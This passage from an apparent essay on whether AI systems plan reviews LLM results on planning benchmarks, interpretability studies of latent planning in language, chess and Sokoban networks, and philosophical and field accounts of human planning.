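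Obfuscation is supposed to prevent this, and the weaker models did solve far fewer tasks with it. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 157 solved tasks to 93, a loss of 41%. GPT-5 lost 26%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6%.

The researchers then read Gemini's reasoning traces and found that it often recognised the puzzles despite the meaningless names used in them. For example, it would identify a puzzle as Sokoban because it had a grid on which something pushes something else. Gemini consistently recognised the Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport domains, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

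This gave Corrêa and colleagues a useful, unplanned comparison. In the four domains that Gemini didn't recognise, obfuscation reduced the number of tasks it solved by only 4, 1, 1 and 1, taking its total there from 141 to 134. They conclude that its ability can't be reduced to recalling domains. Their results for the four domains that Gemini did recognise also support this, because its total there fell by seven too, from 104 to 97. If recognition had been raising its scores, they should have fallen more in the domains it didn't recognise.

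The evidence about what Gemini recognised is the weak point. A model could use what it learned from text about lifts without writing the word "lift". Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) also note in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, a Google DeepMind study, that the traces Google makes available are summaries that leave much out.

Even if Gemini had recognised all eight, knowing that a puzzle is Sokoban wouldn't have told it where to push the boxes. Articles about Sokoban can teach methods for solving new puzzles, such as never pushing a box into a corner unless it belongs there. Human experts learn methods from books too. On the performance view, a remembered method that solves new tasks is as good as an invented one, and only remembered answers would be a problem.

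Bohnet and colleagues disguised Blocksworld more thoroughly by rewriting it as a puzzle about a network, where the table became a "root", the blocks became nodes, and the arm became a "transfer node" with room for one link. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on both versions, with tasks that required it to dig more and more blocks out of separate towers and build one new tower from them. In the ordinary version, it sometimes found the shortest possible plan with more than 100 blocks to collect, whereas the classical planners reached their limit at about 25. It also found shortest plans in the network version, but it began to fail at around 90 blocks and failed consistently after 150.

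These results need some discounting. The classical planners had only 60 seconds per task, compared with half an hour in the eight-domain test. The researchers write of "near-perfect precision", but by their own count the system found a shortest plan for only 21% of the tasks in this series and a valid plan for about 58%. The tasks are also easy to break up, since each tower holds one wanted block and a planner can deal with the towers one by one. When the researchers put two wanted blocks in each tower, the share of valid plans stayed about the same but the share of shortest plans fell to 10%. That looks like a system with a good method for independent towers and a clumsier one for the rest, rather than a system that remembers answers.

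### Corridors, new domains and new names

Other recent studies found much poorer results, and it matters which models they tested.

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduced Sokoban to a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other, and a single box between them. The only way to win is to keep walking, so the model just has to give the right number of moves. The researchers gave corridors drawn in typed characters to DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and OpenAI's open model GPT-oss 120B. Accuracy dropped once a solution needed more than about 25 moves, and the models failed almost completely on the longest corridors.

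The researchers attribute the failures to miscounting. If a model loses count with probability *p* at each square, it gets a corridor of length *ℓ* right with probability roughly (1 − *p*)^*ℓ*, which shrinks quickly as the corridor gets longer. A second experiment, in which GPT-5-mini described the corridor in PDDL and a classical planner did the planning, supports this explanation. The results were only slightly better, and the failures often occurred because the model described a corridor of the wrong size. In the eight-domain test, where the models received Sokoban in PDDL and didn't have to count characters, DeepSeek-R1 solved 10 of 45 puzzles that were far more complicated than a corridor.

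A defender of the performance view can't easily dismiss the corridor results as not being about planning. Such a defender credits a model's successes without asking how it produced them, so can't excuse its failures by pointing to their cause. If a user types in a map and gets back a plan that stops short of the goal, the plan is invalid and counts against the model. A model may therefore be reliable when a task is written down one way and unreliable when it is written down another way.

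*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger reason for caution. The researchers took a very small open model, with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and trained it further on 40,000 solved tasks from ten competition domains. On new tasks from those domains, 82.9% of its plans were valid, but it solved none of 500 tasks from two domains it had not trained on. Its steps there were mostly legal, but it wandered or went in circles without getting nearer the goal. It was also very sensitive to layout. When the researchers trained and tested a version that left out the step numbers and brackets, its Blocksworld score was 4% instead of 90%. Adding a round of training that rewarded plans accepted by VAL recovered most of the lost score in Blocksworld, but the score on the two new domains stayed at zero.

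If Belcamino and colleagues had tested only the ten familiar domains, their model would have looked like a decent planner. The performance view therefore has to require valid plans in many domains, including unfamiliar ones. Their results provide little evidence about Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far more capable model that solved tasks in all eight domains with the names scrambled.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, repeated the renaming test more gradually. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B, a 2024 model from Alibaba, the same 40 Blocksworld tasks several times, each time replacing more of the names with nonsense. It solved 67.5% with the ordinary names and 40.0% when all of them had been replaced. Only the names had changed, so they must have caused the drop, although 40 tasks are too few to measure its size precisely. The result fits the pattern among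 the older and weaker models in the eight-domain test.

Another doubt is whether planning is a single ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave 11 open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, 1,040 questions about planning tasks. Some questions were local, such as whether an action can be taken in a given state or what state it leads to. Others were about the whole task, such as whether any sequence of actions could reach a given state, or which facts must become true at some point in every valid plan. (In the three-block puzzle, "A is clear" is such a fact.) A statistical model with two abilities fitted the answers better than a model with one. Increasing model size and reasoning length improved the local ability but had little effect on the global one.

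If that holds for stronger models too, a rising count of valid plans could hide a weakness in other areas, such as recognising impossible tasks. That would depend on working out what can be reached, which is the ability that improved least. But Huang and colleagues didn't test any of the largest models, and the eight-domain results strongly suggest that the best ones have some grasp of where a sequence of actions can lead.

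Some evidence from outside PDDL comes from *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), which reports that a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, completed 48.4% of 157 planning tasks in simulated environments. The results varied widely even between two simulators of housework, with 71.4% in VirtualHome and 15.0% in ALFRED. A model can fail such tasks for reasons besides planning, such as misreading a scene. Still, a defender of the performance view who says that models can plan "in many domains" should probably limit that claim to domains whose rules have been written down.

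### A table of every plan

The usual objection to judging by performance is that a system could perform perfectly in a stupid way. Three blocks can stand on a table in 13 different arrangements, which gives 156 ways to choose a start and a different finish. Someone could store a valid plan for each in a small file. A program that looked up the right plan and printed it would never get a three-block task wrong, but few people would say it was planning.

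The philosopher Ned Block made the general form of this argument in 1981, against the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can hold a sensible conversation. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to some length and replies by finding one that begins like the conversation so far and giving its next line. It would talk as well as a person, but Block thought all the intelligence in its replies belonged to the people who had compiled the conversations. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, and not just on the behaviour.

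Requiring generalisation rules out the three-block table, which fails once a fourth block is added. It also rules out a table covering every published planning task, since researchers can always invent another domain. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues invented two for their tests with VAL, one about hospital beds and another about sharing work between servers. The models did not do systematically worse on these than on the classic domains.

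Real models can't be tables that store a whole plan for every task. Ten blocks have 58,941,091 arrangements. Since each task pairs a starting arrangement with a goal, there are about 3.5 quadrillion tasks, or roughly 5,000 for each of DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters. With 477 blocks, the number of ways to build a single tower has more than a thousand digits. This doesn't refute Kambhampati, whose approximate retrieval combines pieces and doesn't need whole stored plans. But if combining pieces solves hundreds of new tasks, a defender of the performance view will call it planning.

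Some systems write down their general method. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) describes using a language model to write a short Python program meant to solve every task in a domain. Such programs have solved all the test tasks in 14 domains. Unlike a lookup table, a page-long program can produce plans for any number of tasks. Passing the tests doesn't show that the program works on untested tasks, so the paper's aim is to replace the tests with a proof.

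Block's own machine is harder to exclude. A planning version of it would store a plan for every possible task up to some length, in every possible domain. No task would be new to it, so it could never fail a test of generalisation. Nobody could build it, but Block's argument requires only that it be conceivable.

A defender of the performance view might accept that the giant table can plan, since it would be as useful to the dispatcher as any planner. Or they could require a system to be much smaller than a list of its answers, which would exclude the giant table but not classical planners, Python programs or language models. This requirement is very undemanding, but it concerns what is inside the system, so the view would no longer be about performance alone.

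The second answer is better, because tests are informative partly because the number of possible tasks is so large. Corrêa and colleagues tried only 360 of them. Their results are evidence about the rest only because the models can't have stored the answers and must be using something that carries over to other tasks. So for actual machines, success on new tasks in new domains is good evidence of planning, though Block's argument shows that it is not a complete definition.

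### Lucky guesses and reliable hunches

A program that picks six Blocksworld actions at random has about one chance in 34 million of printing Candidate 3. If it did, the plan would be valid, but the program would almost certainly fail on the next task, so a requirement to generalise excludes it.

Kambhampati also denies that a random program is planning when it happens to guess a valid plan, because it can't establish that the guess is right. On the performance view, the program isn't planning because it can't reliably repeat its success. Both explanations fit this case, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

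Suppose a dispatcher chooses routes by hunch, and her routes have worked for twenty years in several cities, but she cannot say why any of them will work. Kambhampati's condition therefore implies that she has never planned a route. The performance view implies that she is very good at planning them, which seems closer to how people would describe her. Kambhampati's condition does better when something unusual happens. If a bridge closes and she has no idea which of today's routes depended on it, her colleagues may wonder how much planning she was doing. A defender of the performance view can reply that repairing a plan is one more task on which to test her.

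### Who vouched for the 245 plans

Gemini wrote the 245 plans, but VAL established that they were valid. If planning requires checking, this is a serious problem for the claim that Gemini planned. It matters much less on the performance view, because VAL only tested the plans, much as a driving examiner tests whether someone can drive without doing any of the driving. VAL gave the models no hints, and they had only one attempt, so unlike Clever Hans, they had no one steering them towards the answer.

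How a system fails affects what "reliably" means. Scorpion Maidu is sound, so it returns no plan when it fails, whereas a language model can return an invalid plan that looks like a valid one. If Gemini answered every time, a user without the plan validator VAL would have had 360 candidate plans, 115 of them invalid, with no labels to show which (unless the model could have supplied them itself).

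A defender of the performance view has to decide how to measure reliability. Gemini solves about the same share of tasks as Scorpion Maidu, but a much smaller share of the plans it returns work. About one in three of Gemini's plans fails, which would be unacceptable from a travel agent, though few travel agents get tasks this hard.

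## The view that planning is a process inside the model

Scorpion Maidu, the best of the classical planners in the eight-domain test, failed on about a third of the tasks. Few people would deny that it was planning on those tasks too, since it ran the same kind of search on every task. Ned Block's imaginary table of answers is the opposite case, because it always prints a valid plan but never seems to plan.

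Both cases suggest that planning is a process inside a system, and that good plans are only evidence of it. On this view, fluent text doesn't settle whether a chatbot planned, because the chatbot might be repeating a familiar list. Correct output doesn't settle it either, because a chatbot can reach a correct answer in more than one way. To find out, somebody has to look at how the chatbot produced the answer.

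It is easy to tell whether a classical planner runs a planning process, because anyone can read its program. It is harder with a language model, because nobody wrote the rules it follows, and they are spread over billions of parameters. Some of a reasoning model's planning may be visible in its reasoning trace, if the trace reflects what the model is really doing. Latent planning is harder to detect because it takes place in the model's internal activity and never appears in its text.

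### Three things a planner might do

Go back to the three blocks, with C on A and the goal of A on B on C. A builder might do any of the following before moving anything:

- **Hold a goal in advance.** She has "B on C" in mind before she touches a block.
- **Work back from it.** She reasons that A has to end up on B, that A must therefore be clear, and that C has to come off it first.
- **Evaluate candidates.** She considers putting A on B straight away, sees that B would then be stuck, and drops the idea.

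People often keep a goal in mind, reason backwards from it, or weigh alternatives without doing all three. A commuter has the office in mind all the way there but follows the usual route out of habit. A cook who starts from the finished dish and takes the first chain of steps that leads to it has reasoned backwards without weighing alternatives. Simple forward search tests every state it reaches against the goal but never reasons backwards.

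Researchers who report that a network "plans" may have found any of the three, and most of the disagreement about their results comes from this ambiguity.

### Why finding the future word is not enough

Researchers usually look inside a network with a probe, a small program trained to predict something from the network's internal activity. If a probe can predict which word a language model will write ten words from now, that suggests but doesn't prove that the model has already selected the word.

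A model's later output can be predictable even if the model didn't plan it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Its output is easy to predict many numbers ahead, but counting in twos takes no planning. Probes also detect information that a network contains but never uses.

Hanna and Ameisen tested an earlier claim that models plan. Other researchers had trained probes to predict which animal a model would introduce in the next sentence of a children's story, and had taken the probes' success as a sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen got similar results, with scores of 0.6 to 0.7 (out of 1) for the Llama model used in the earlier study. Then they took two stories that led to different animals and copied the model's activity at every layer from the end of one prompt into the other. If that activity had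 determined the animal, the second story's animal should have changed to match the first's. It did so less than 10% of the time, and the story usually kept its original animal. The wording before the animal also showed no sign of preparation. For example, one sentence introduced "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives fit many other animals.

Hanna and Ameisen therefore require two causal conditions for latent planning. The model must have an internal representation of some future word or concept, and that representation must:

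1. cause the model to produce the word or concept later (forward planning);
2. cause the model to write something beforehand that prepares for it (backward planning).

Their example of a case that meets only the first condition is a model writing "The capital of Texas is Austin". The model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and erasing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But "is" comes next whatever the capital is called, so the representation of "Austin" probably had no part in producing "is".

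The first condition is a strict version of holding a goal in advance, and the second is a version of working back. Neither requires the model to evaluate anything.

### An accountant

The choice between "a" and "an" in English is a convenient test for the second condition because it depends on the next word. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a writer has to choose "an" before writing "accountant".

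Hanna and Ameisen collected 458 such descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which required "an". They gave the descriptions to models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, which differ in size but are otherwise similar. They also used sums such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to write "is" because the word after it is "1".

| Qwen-3 parameters | Writes "an" when needed | Writes "is" when needed | Features for the planned word, when "an" is needed |
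|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | never | mostly fails | seldom active |
| 4 billion | sometimes | slightly less than half the time | active mainly when the model gets it right |
| 8 billion | more often | always | active mainly when the model gets it right |
| 14 billion | over 80% of the time | always | active in both cases |

The smaller models could do the subtraction but did not adjust an earlier word to fit a later one, so they would write "there are 1 dog".

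To see how the adjustment worked, the researchers broke the models' activity down into features, each of which ideally responds to a single concept. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", before the model had written "a" or "an". These activated other features that promote "an", and the model wrote "an".

The researchers then set the features for the planned word to zero where a model had correctly written "an", which made "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly written "a", they multiplied the features by five, and "an" became much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. Neither intervention had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because the models write "a" by default and only "an" requires looking ahead.

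Hanna and Ameisen tried to rule out two explanations that don't involve planning. The first is that the "accountant" features resemble the word "an" and promote it directly, but most of the effect disappeared when the researchers held all the other features fixed so that only the direct effect remained. The second is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, which is harder to believe of "is 1 dog".

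The largest of these models represents a word one step ahead and uses it to choose the word that comes before. People do the same when they say "an accountant", and wouldn't expect it to be called planning. The ability is also inconsistent. The models did worse in Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, and the researchers found few features for the planned word. They think the models learn such abilities one at a time, starting with those that most improve their predictions in training.

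### One couplet, three models

Rhyming requires thinking ahead, since a poet who waits until the end of the line to choose a rhyme may find that no word fits. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "a powerful habit" and the words leading up to it changed as well. They also inserted a new final word, either "rabbit" or "green", into the model's activity on 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the model wrote a line that ended with that word. Haiku meets both conditions here, over a distance of several words.

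The Qwen-3 models mostly don't plan their rhymes in advance. Hanna and Ameisen gave them the first lines of 985 couplets, and the 14-billion-parameter model found a full rhyme for about 60%. It usually started the second line with little preparation for the rhyme. Near the end of that line, features that respond to line endings became active, and the model attended to the end of the first line for the sound it had to match.

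The researchers suppressed that sound at the end of the first line and boosted a different one. The larger models then rhymed with the new sound about 40% of the time, so the boosted sound influenced a word they wrote much later. To test for backward planning, the researchers cut the last word off both the original line and the altered line, and had the models finish each while they kept boosting the new sound. If the models had built the altered line to suit the new rhyme, it should have been easier to finish, but which line they were given made hardly any difference.

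A rhyming sound is an easy goal, though, because many words end in "-ayed" and a model can steer almost any line towards one of them in its last few words. A specific word such as "rabbit" is harder, because the rest of the sentence has to make sense with it. Hanna and Ameisen found a few cases where the larger models represented a specific word in advance, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the phrase "in the night", but these were rare.

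Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. It produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes about as well as Haiku's line, but the features for "habit" mattered only immediately before the word itself. The researchers call this improvisation. For people who think that planning is an internal process, this is a strong example, because the two models wrote similar lines by different processes and nobody could have told the processes apart by reading the poems.

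### Changing the words and preparing for them

Nainani and colleagues wanted a definition that would work for any text. They say a model is planning for a future word if one of its features meets two conditions. First, the word must be among those the feature promotes most strongly. Second, suppressing the feature early on must change the next word, change at least one of the words in between, and remove the future word from the text.

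The researchers applied this to 60 short programming tasks that Gemma had solved. One was to compute tetrahedral numbers, for which the model used the formula *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. When it was about to write the first bracket, it already had an active feature for the "2" in (*n* + 2). When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model wrote a different, incorrect program. In other tasks, and sometimes at the next word of the same task, the model improvised. The researchers set aside cases they couldn't classify, such as when the future word had already appeared in the prompt or when suppressing the feature produced gibberish.

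Nainani and colleagues' definition is easier to satisfy than Hanna and Ameisen's because it requires the words in between to change, but doesn't require the new words to suit the goal. In the Qwen couplets, altering the rhyme changed the middle of the line without making it better suited to the new rhyme. Such a result could count as planning under Nainani and colleagues' definition, but is evidence against planning under Hanna and Ameisen's. The stricter definition seems right if the aim is to detect whether a model works backward from a goal, because knocking out an important feature can change the text for many reasons.

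The wrong tetrahedral program is hard to interpret. The model may have chosen the formula and been working towards its last factor, or the feature may have helped the model recognise which formula it needed, and the brackets and numbers followed from that.

None of these experiments shows a language model evaluating candidates. The closest is the Haiku experiment, in which "rabbit" and "habit" were active together. But a model that assigns probabilities to many words will often have two likely ones at once, and it can end up with one of them because that word was more likely from the start. If the model were evaluating the two words, something about the line ahead would count against "habit".

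### Looking ahead in chess

Board games make it easier to see what counts as an alternative. Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without this search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. On its own, the network processes a position once and outputs a suggested move.

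The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker network did not. In each, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. The network has separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so they could replace the activity on one square with activity from a slightly altered board and see how much worse the suggested move became.

The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important to the network's choice of first move. Disturbing that square in one of the middle layers was enough, on average, to reduce a 50% preference for the correct first move to 13%. Disturbing an unrelated square had a much smaller effect. The researchers also found a connection that carries information from the landing square of the later move to that of the earlier one. Cutting this connection changed only one number out of about 1.5 million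 of its kind, but did serious damage in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could identify the later move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

The network therefore represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues say they didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested a chess network on 609 puzzles that have two roughly equal solutions. Disturbing the square of a later move in one solution often made the network favour the first move of the other. The later moves in each line therefore affected the choice between them, which looks like a comparison. Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves, though the traces were faint by then. Cruz leaves open whether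 this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The paper does not show the network dropping a line because it had found a flaw.

### Dead ends in Sokoban

Better evidence of rejection comes from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which studied a network that had learned the game Sokoban by trial and reward, without being given a model of what its moves do. The paper's definition of planning is the most demanding in this group. It requires an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be guided by them when it acts.

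The researchers trained probes to read, for every square, whether a box would later be pushed off it and in which direction. Combined, the probes' outputs showed routes across the board, which the researchers could watch develop before the agent moved. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. On some boards the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

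Bush and colleagues showed that the routes guide the agent by building levels with a short route and a long one, then altering the network's activity so that it represented the long one. The agent took the long route in up to 98.8% of attempts when the route was its own, and pushed a box along it in up to 80.6%. The evidence that the network evaluates routes was weaker, because it consisted of examples in which the network appeared to switch from one route to another.

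*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how a similar network does this. The network has sets of numbers laid out like the board, and a high number on a square in the "right" set means a box there will go right. Learned connections extend each route by a square or so at a time. Obstacles produce negative numbers, and the same connections pass these back along the route, which erases its last few steps and lets another route replace it.

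When two workable routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The researchers confirmed this on a level with two equally good routes: when they cut the connections between "down" and "right", both routes stayed active.

In classical planning, a route that runs into a wall contains an inapplicable action, and this network removes such routes for roughly that reason. This is a kind of check, learned in training and carried out before the agent acts. It is far from sound, and some of what the network does is cruder than it looks. For example, the network usually settles on a short route because the route's two ends meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it compares the lengths of routes.

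### Which of the three the evidence supports

| Case | Holds a goal in advance | Works back from it | Evaluates candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (14 billion), "an accountant" | yes | yes, by one word | no evidence |
| Qwen-3 (14 billion), couplets | yes, the rhyming sound | rarely | no evidence |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, couplets | yes | yes, over most of a line | two candidates present, no sign of testing |
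| Gemma-2-2B, the carrot couplet | no | no | no evidence |
| Gemma-2-2B, some programs | yes | possibly | no evidence |
| Leela's network, chess puzzles | yes, a later move | yes | compares two lines |
| Sokoban networks | yes | yes | yes, drops blocked routes |

The right-hand column shows why "planning is an internal process" isn't yet a definition. Haiku was planning when it wrote its rabbit couplet by Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, which leave out evaluation, but it has not been shown to have planned by those of Bush and colleagues, which require it. Like Kambhampati, Bush and colleagues require a test of whether the plan will work, but they accept a fallible one, even if it happens inside the network where no one can inspect it.

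Evaluation seems to matter most for the three blocks. A builder can hold "A on B" in mind, work back from it by taking C off A, and still end up with Candidate 2 if she doesn't notice the clash with the other half of the goal.

The experiments on language models don't rule out that these models can evaluate candidates internally. They looked for words that a model was aiming at, and a rejected option is harder to find because it leaves no trace in the text. The models were also small or old by the standards of 2026. Hanna and Ameisen expect more planning from models trained by trial and reward, because these models have to continue from their own earlier mistakes, whereas ordinary training always supplies the correct previous word. The Sokoban networks learned this way, and reasoning models partly do too.

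None of these studies traced a language model through a Blocksworld task. Gemini 3.1 Pro may or may not use something like the Sokoban mechanism when it solves one, and outsiders can't check because Google doesn't publish the model's parameters. The main practical drawback of this view is that whether a model plans internally is a sensible question, but hardly anyone can answer it for the best models.

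### Good plans and poor first steps

A network can also find the right move and not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network would have made if it had stopped at each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some layer and then dropped. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described was working normally in these puzzles, but later layers replaced the correct move with a safer one, usually a quiet move instead of a sacrifice.

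When the researchers gave the network the positions that would follow from the two moves, it rated the position after the correct move higher 97% of the time. Shifting its activity away from caution recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. Caution usually helps in chess, and the last layer makes the network a much stronger player overall. But a researcher who had found only the look-ahead would have wrongly predicted the network's move in all of these puzzles.

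Language models can begin badly too. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) showed two small open models 64 random numbers and asked them to generate more from the same distribution. When that distribution had a mean of 10, Llama's first number averaged about −2. Its later numbers moved towards the true mean, sometimes overshooting on the way. When Llama continued a list it had written itself, its first number averaged about 9. The other model, Qwen, showed the same bias more weakly.

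Yan and colleagues' explanation is that a prompt written by a person leaves it unclear what is wanted, so the model falls back on general patterns, then settles on a plan as its own text accumulates. In a second task, where the models guessed people's heights, their internal activity did predict upcoming numbers better as the list grew. But that evidence comes from decoding alone, and a model repeating a pattern would also become easier to predict. The poor first numbers are more convincing, at least for tasks like this one. The researchers don't know whether the same thing happens in ordinary prose.

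A bad first number does little harm because the next sixty can make up for it, whereas a bad first push in Sokoban may be impossible to recover from.

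## The view that plans are commitments, checked in part and revised in action

People often start on a plan while much of it is still open, because they expect they can recover from a bad step. A couple may book a wedding venue before choosing the music, and a driver may set off for another city without deciding where to stop for lunch. Neither plan is complete enough for a program like VAL to check, but it would be odd to say that the couple and the driver haven't planned. On this view, people can plan without first confirming that the whole plan will work.

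The philosopher Michael Bratman gave the view its best-known form in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. He treats intentions as parts of larger plans, which are usually incomplete. An intention differs from a desire, however strong, because someone who intends to do something has settled on doing it.

### What adopting a plan does

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent. They start from the fact that thinking takes time. An agent that weighed every option before acting might finish with an excellent plan for a situation that had since changed.

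Adopting a plan reduces the thinking left to do. If a woman plans to attend a meeting this afternoon, she has a definite problem to solve, which is how to get there. She can ignore options that would make her miss the meeting, and she can arrange the rest of her day assuming she will be there. This is most of what Bratman and colleagues mean when they say that a plan commits the person who has it.

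Her plan can leave gaps in time, such as a free hour after the meeting. It can also leave the means open. She may decide to buy a book on the way home without choosing a route or deciding whether to pay by card. Leaving these details open is sensible because the world may change before they matter.

Bratman and colleagues reserve the word "plan" for what an agent has adopted, and call the methods it merely knows about "recipes". By that usage, a chatbot's numbered list for the three blocks is a recipe. If the person at the table decides to follow it, that person has a plan. A program that moves the blocks itself could also have one, if what it settled on at the start shapes what it does later.

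### Why a list of ideas is not enough

This view of planning rules out a good deal, though it may sound very relaxed. The philosopher Cariani writes in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, "Not any bundle of intentions makes a plan." For example, someone who intends to cook pasta on Saturday also has to intend to get the ingredients by then.

Plans have to be consistent, both with each other and with what the planner believes. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, explains this roughly as requiring that the entire plan could be carried out if the planner's beliefs are true. Desires don't have to meet this requirement. A man can rationally want to play basketball and finish a paper today even if he knows he can't do both, but it would be irrational for him to *intend* to do both.

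A brainstorm is more like a set of desires, which can conflict. A chatbot can suggest both a beach wedding and a mountain wedding because the couple hasn't adopted either. Once they adopt a list as their plan, they have to change the date or the band if they know the band is away that day.

People can also pursue two incompatible things without planning to achieve both. Bratman imagines someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, on machines linked so that nobody can hit both targets. Trying for both is reasonable, since each is hard to hit and either earns a reward. He concludes that the player intends to try for each target but doesn't intend to hit each. A program that tries several candidate plans in case one works is doing much the same thing.

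Plans must also contain the means to their ends, though not all at once. Bratman and colleagues require the agent to fill in the steps it believes necessary by the time it needs them. The woman can leave the house without knowing how she will pay for the book, but she has to know by the time she reaches the till.

These demands are weaker than validity in two ways. They apply to what the planner believes, so a couple who don't know the band is away have a coherent plan that will fail. They also require only that the planner know of nothing that would prevent the plan from working. Kambhampati wants a planner to be able to show that a plan works, whereas Bratman's planner is closer to the NASA reviewers who certify only that they have no objection.

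Many of the mistakes that language models make would still violate the demands. A builder violates them if she intends to start by picking up A when she can see C on top of it and knows that she can't lift a covered block. On this view, a model that knows the rules and proposes an impossible first step is therefore still at fault. Candidate 2, which leaves A on B and B on the table, is easier to defend, because a builder who treats its four moves as a beginning can take A off again and finish the tower.

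Even a full consistency check can be as hard as planning. Suppose the builder has decided only on the final tower. Her plan is consistent if some sequence of legal moves would build it, and finding out whether one exists means solving the planning problem. Bratman and colleagues therefore suggest quick, imperfect filters, such as one that rejects any option that overlaps in time with something the agent already intends to do. They accept that a filter may be "leaky" and let through an option that conflicts with the agent's plans, or "clogged" and block one that doesn't.

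### When to think again

An agent must sometimes reconsider its plan to avoid trouble it can foresee, but if it did so at every surprise, the plan would save it no thinking. Bratman and colleagues therefore give the filter an override, a set of conditions under which the agent reopens a settled question.

Cariani gives the example of someone who has bought train tickets and booked a hotel to see a musical in New York, and then learns that a favourite artist is playing near home. The traveller may reconsider and still go to New York. The test for whether to reconsider has to take much less effort than reconsidering, or there would be no point in having one, so it must sometimes be wrong. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when a competing option looks valuable enough in some respect the agent can assess with almost no effort.

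Philosophers disagree about why anyone should obey these rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains that Bratman can't say adopting a plan creates a new reason to carry it out, because then people could make a foolish choice reasonable just by deciding on it. In 1987 he argued instead that coherent, stable plans help people get what they want in the long run. But following a habit that helps in general can be a mistake in a particular case, and it seems strange to call a person rational for following it there. Some critics call the rules a myth and think the only reasons are the ordinary ones for and against each action.

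The dispute matters less for deciding what counts as planning, because both sides can agree that a known clash between two steps is a defect in a plan. A planner who can't notice such clashes, or who notices them and carries on, lacks something that Bratman's theory requires.

### One option at a time

Bratman's theory is mainly about how plans ought to work. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), a study for the US Army, provides evidence about what skilled people do. Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 fire officers, who averaged 23 years of experience, about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which an officer could have done more than one thing, and asked how the officer had chosen.

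The officers had compared two or more options at fewer than 12% of these points. At more than 80%, they recognised the situation as a familiar kind and took the usual action for it. Most decisions took less than a minute. Many officers didn't think they had made a decision at all, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest alternatives themselves, including some that only a foolish beginner would try.

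The officers in the original study mostly acted without imagining the action first. They did so when the situation clearly fitted a familiar pattern, and mainly imagined it first when the fit was doubtful. People often summarise this research by saying that experts take one option and run it through in their imagination, which describes only the less common case.

In one such case, a car had crashed with an unconscious driver trapped inside. The standard procedure was to cut the car open with a hydraulic tool, but the commander noticed that the roof supports were already severed and wondered whether the crew could push the roof off and lift the driver out. The commander spent a few seconds imagining how the crew would turn the driver and support the driver's back. After going through it at least once more, the commander gave the order, and the plan worked.

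Imagination was less reliable in the rescue of a woman who had jumped from a highway overpass and was dangling from the supports of a sign. The commander first thought of the usual rescue harness, but it fastens from the front. Turning her over would have endangered her and the crew, and attaching it from behind would have strained her back. A second kind of strap had the same problem, and the commander could think of no simple way to adapt it. The fourth idea was a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. The commander considered all this in less than a minute.

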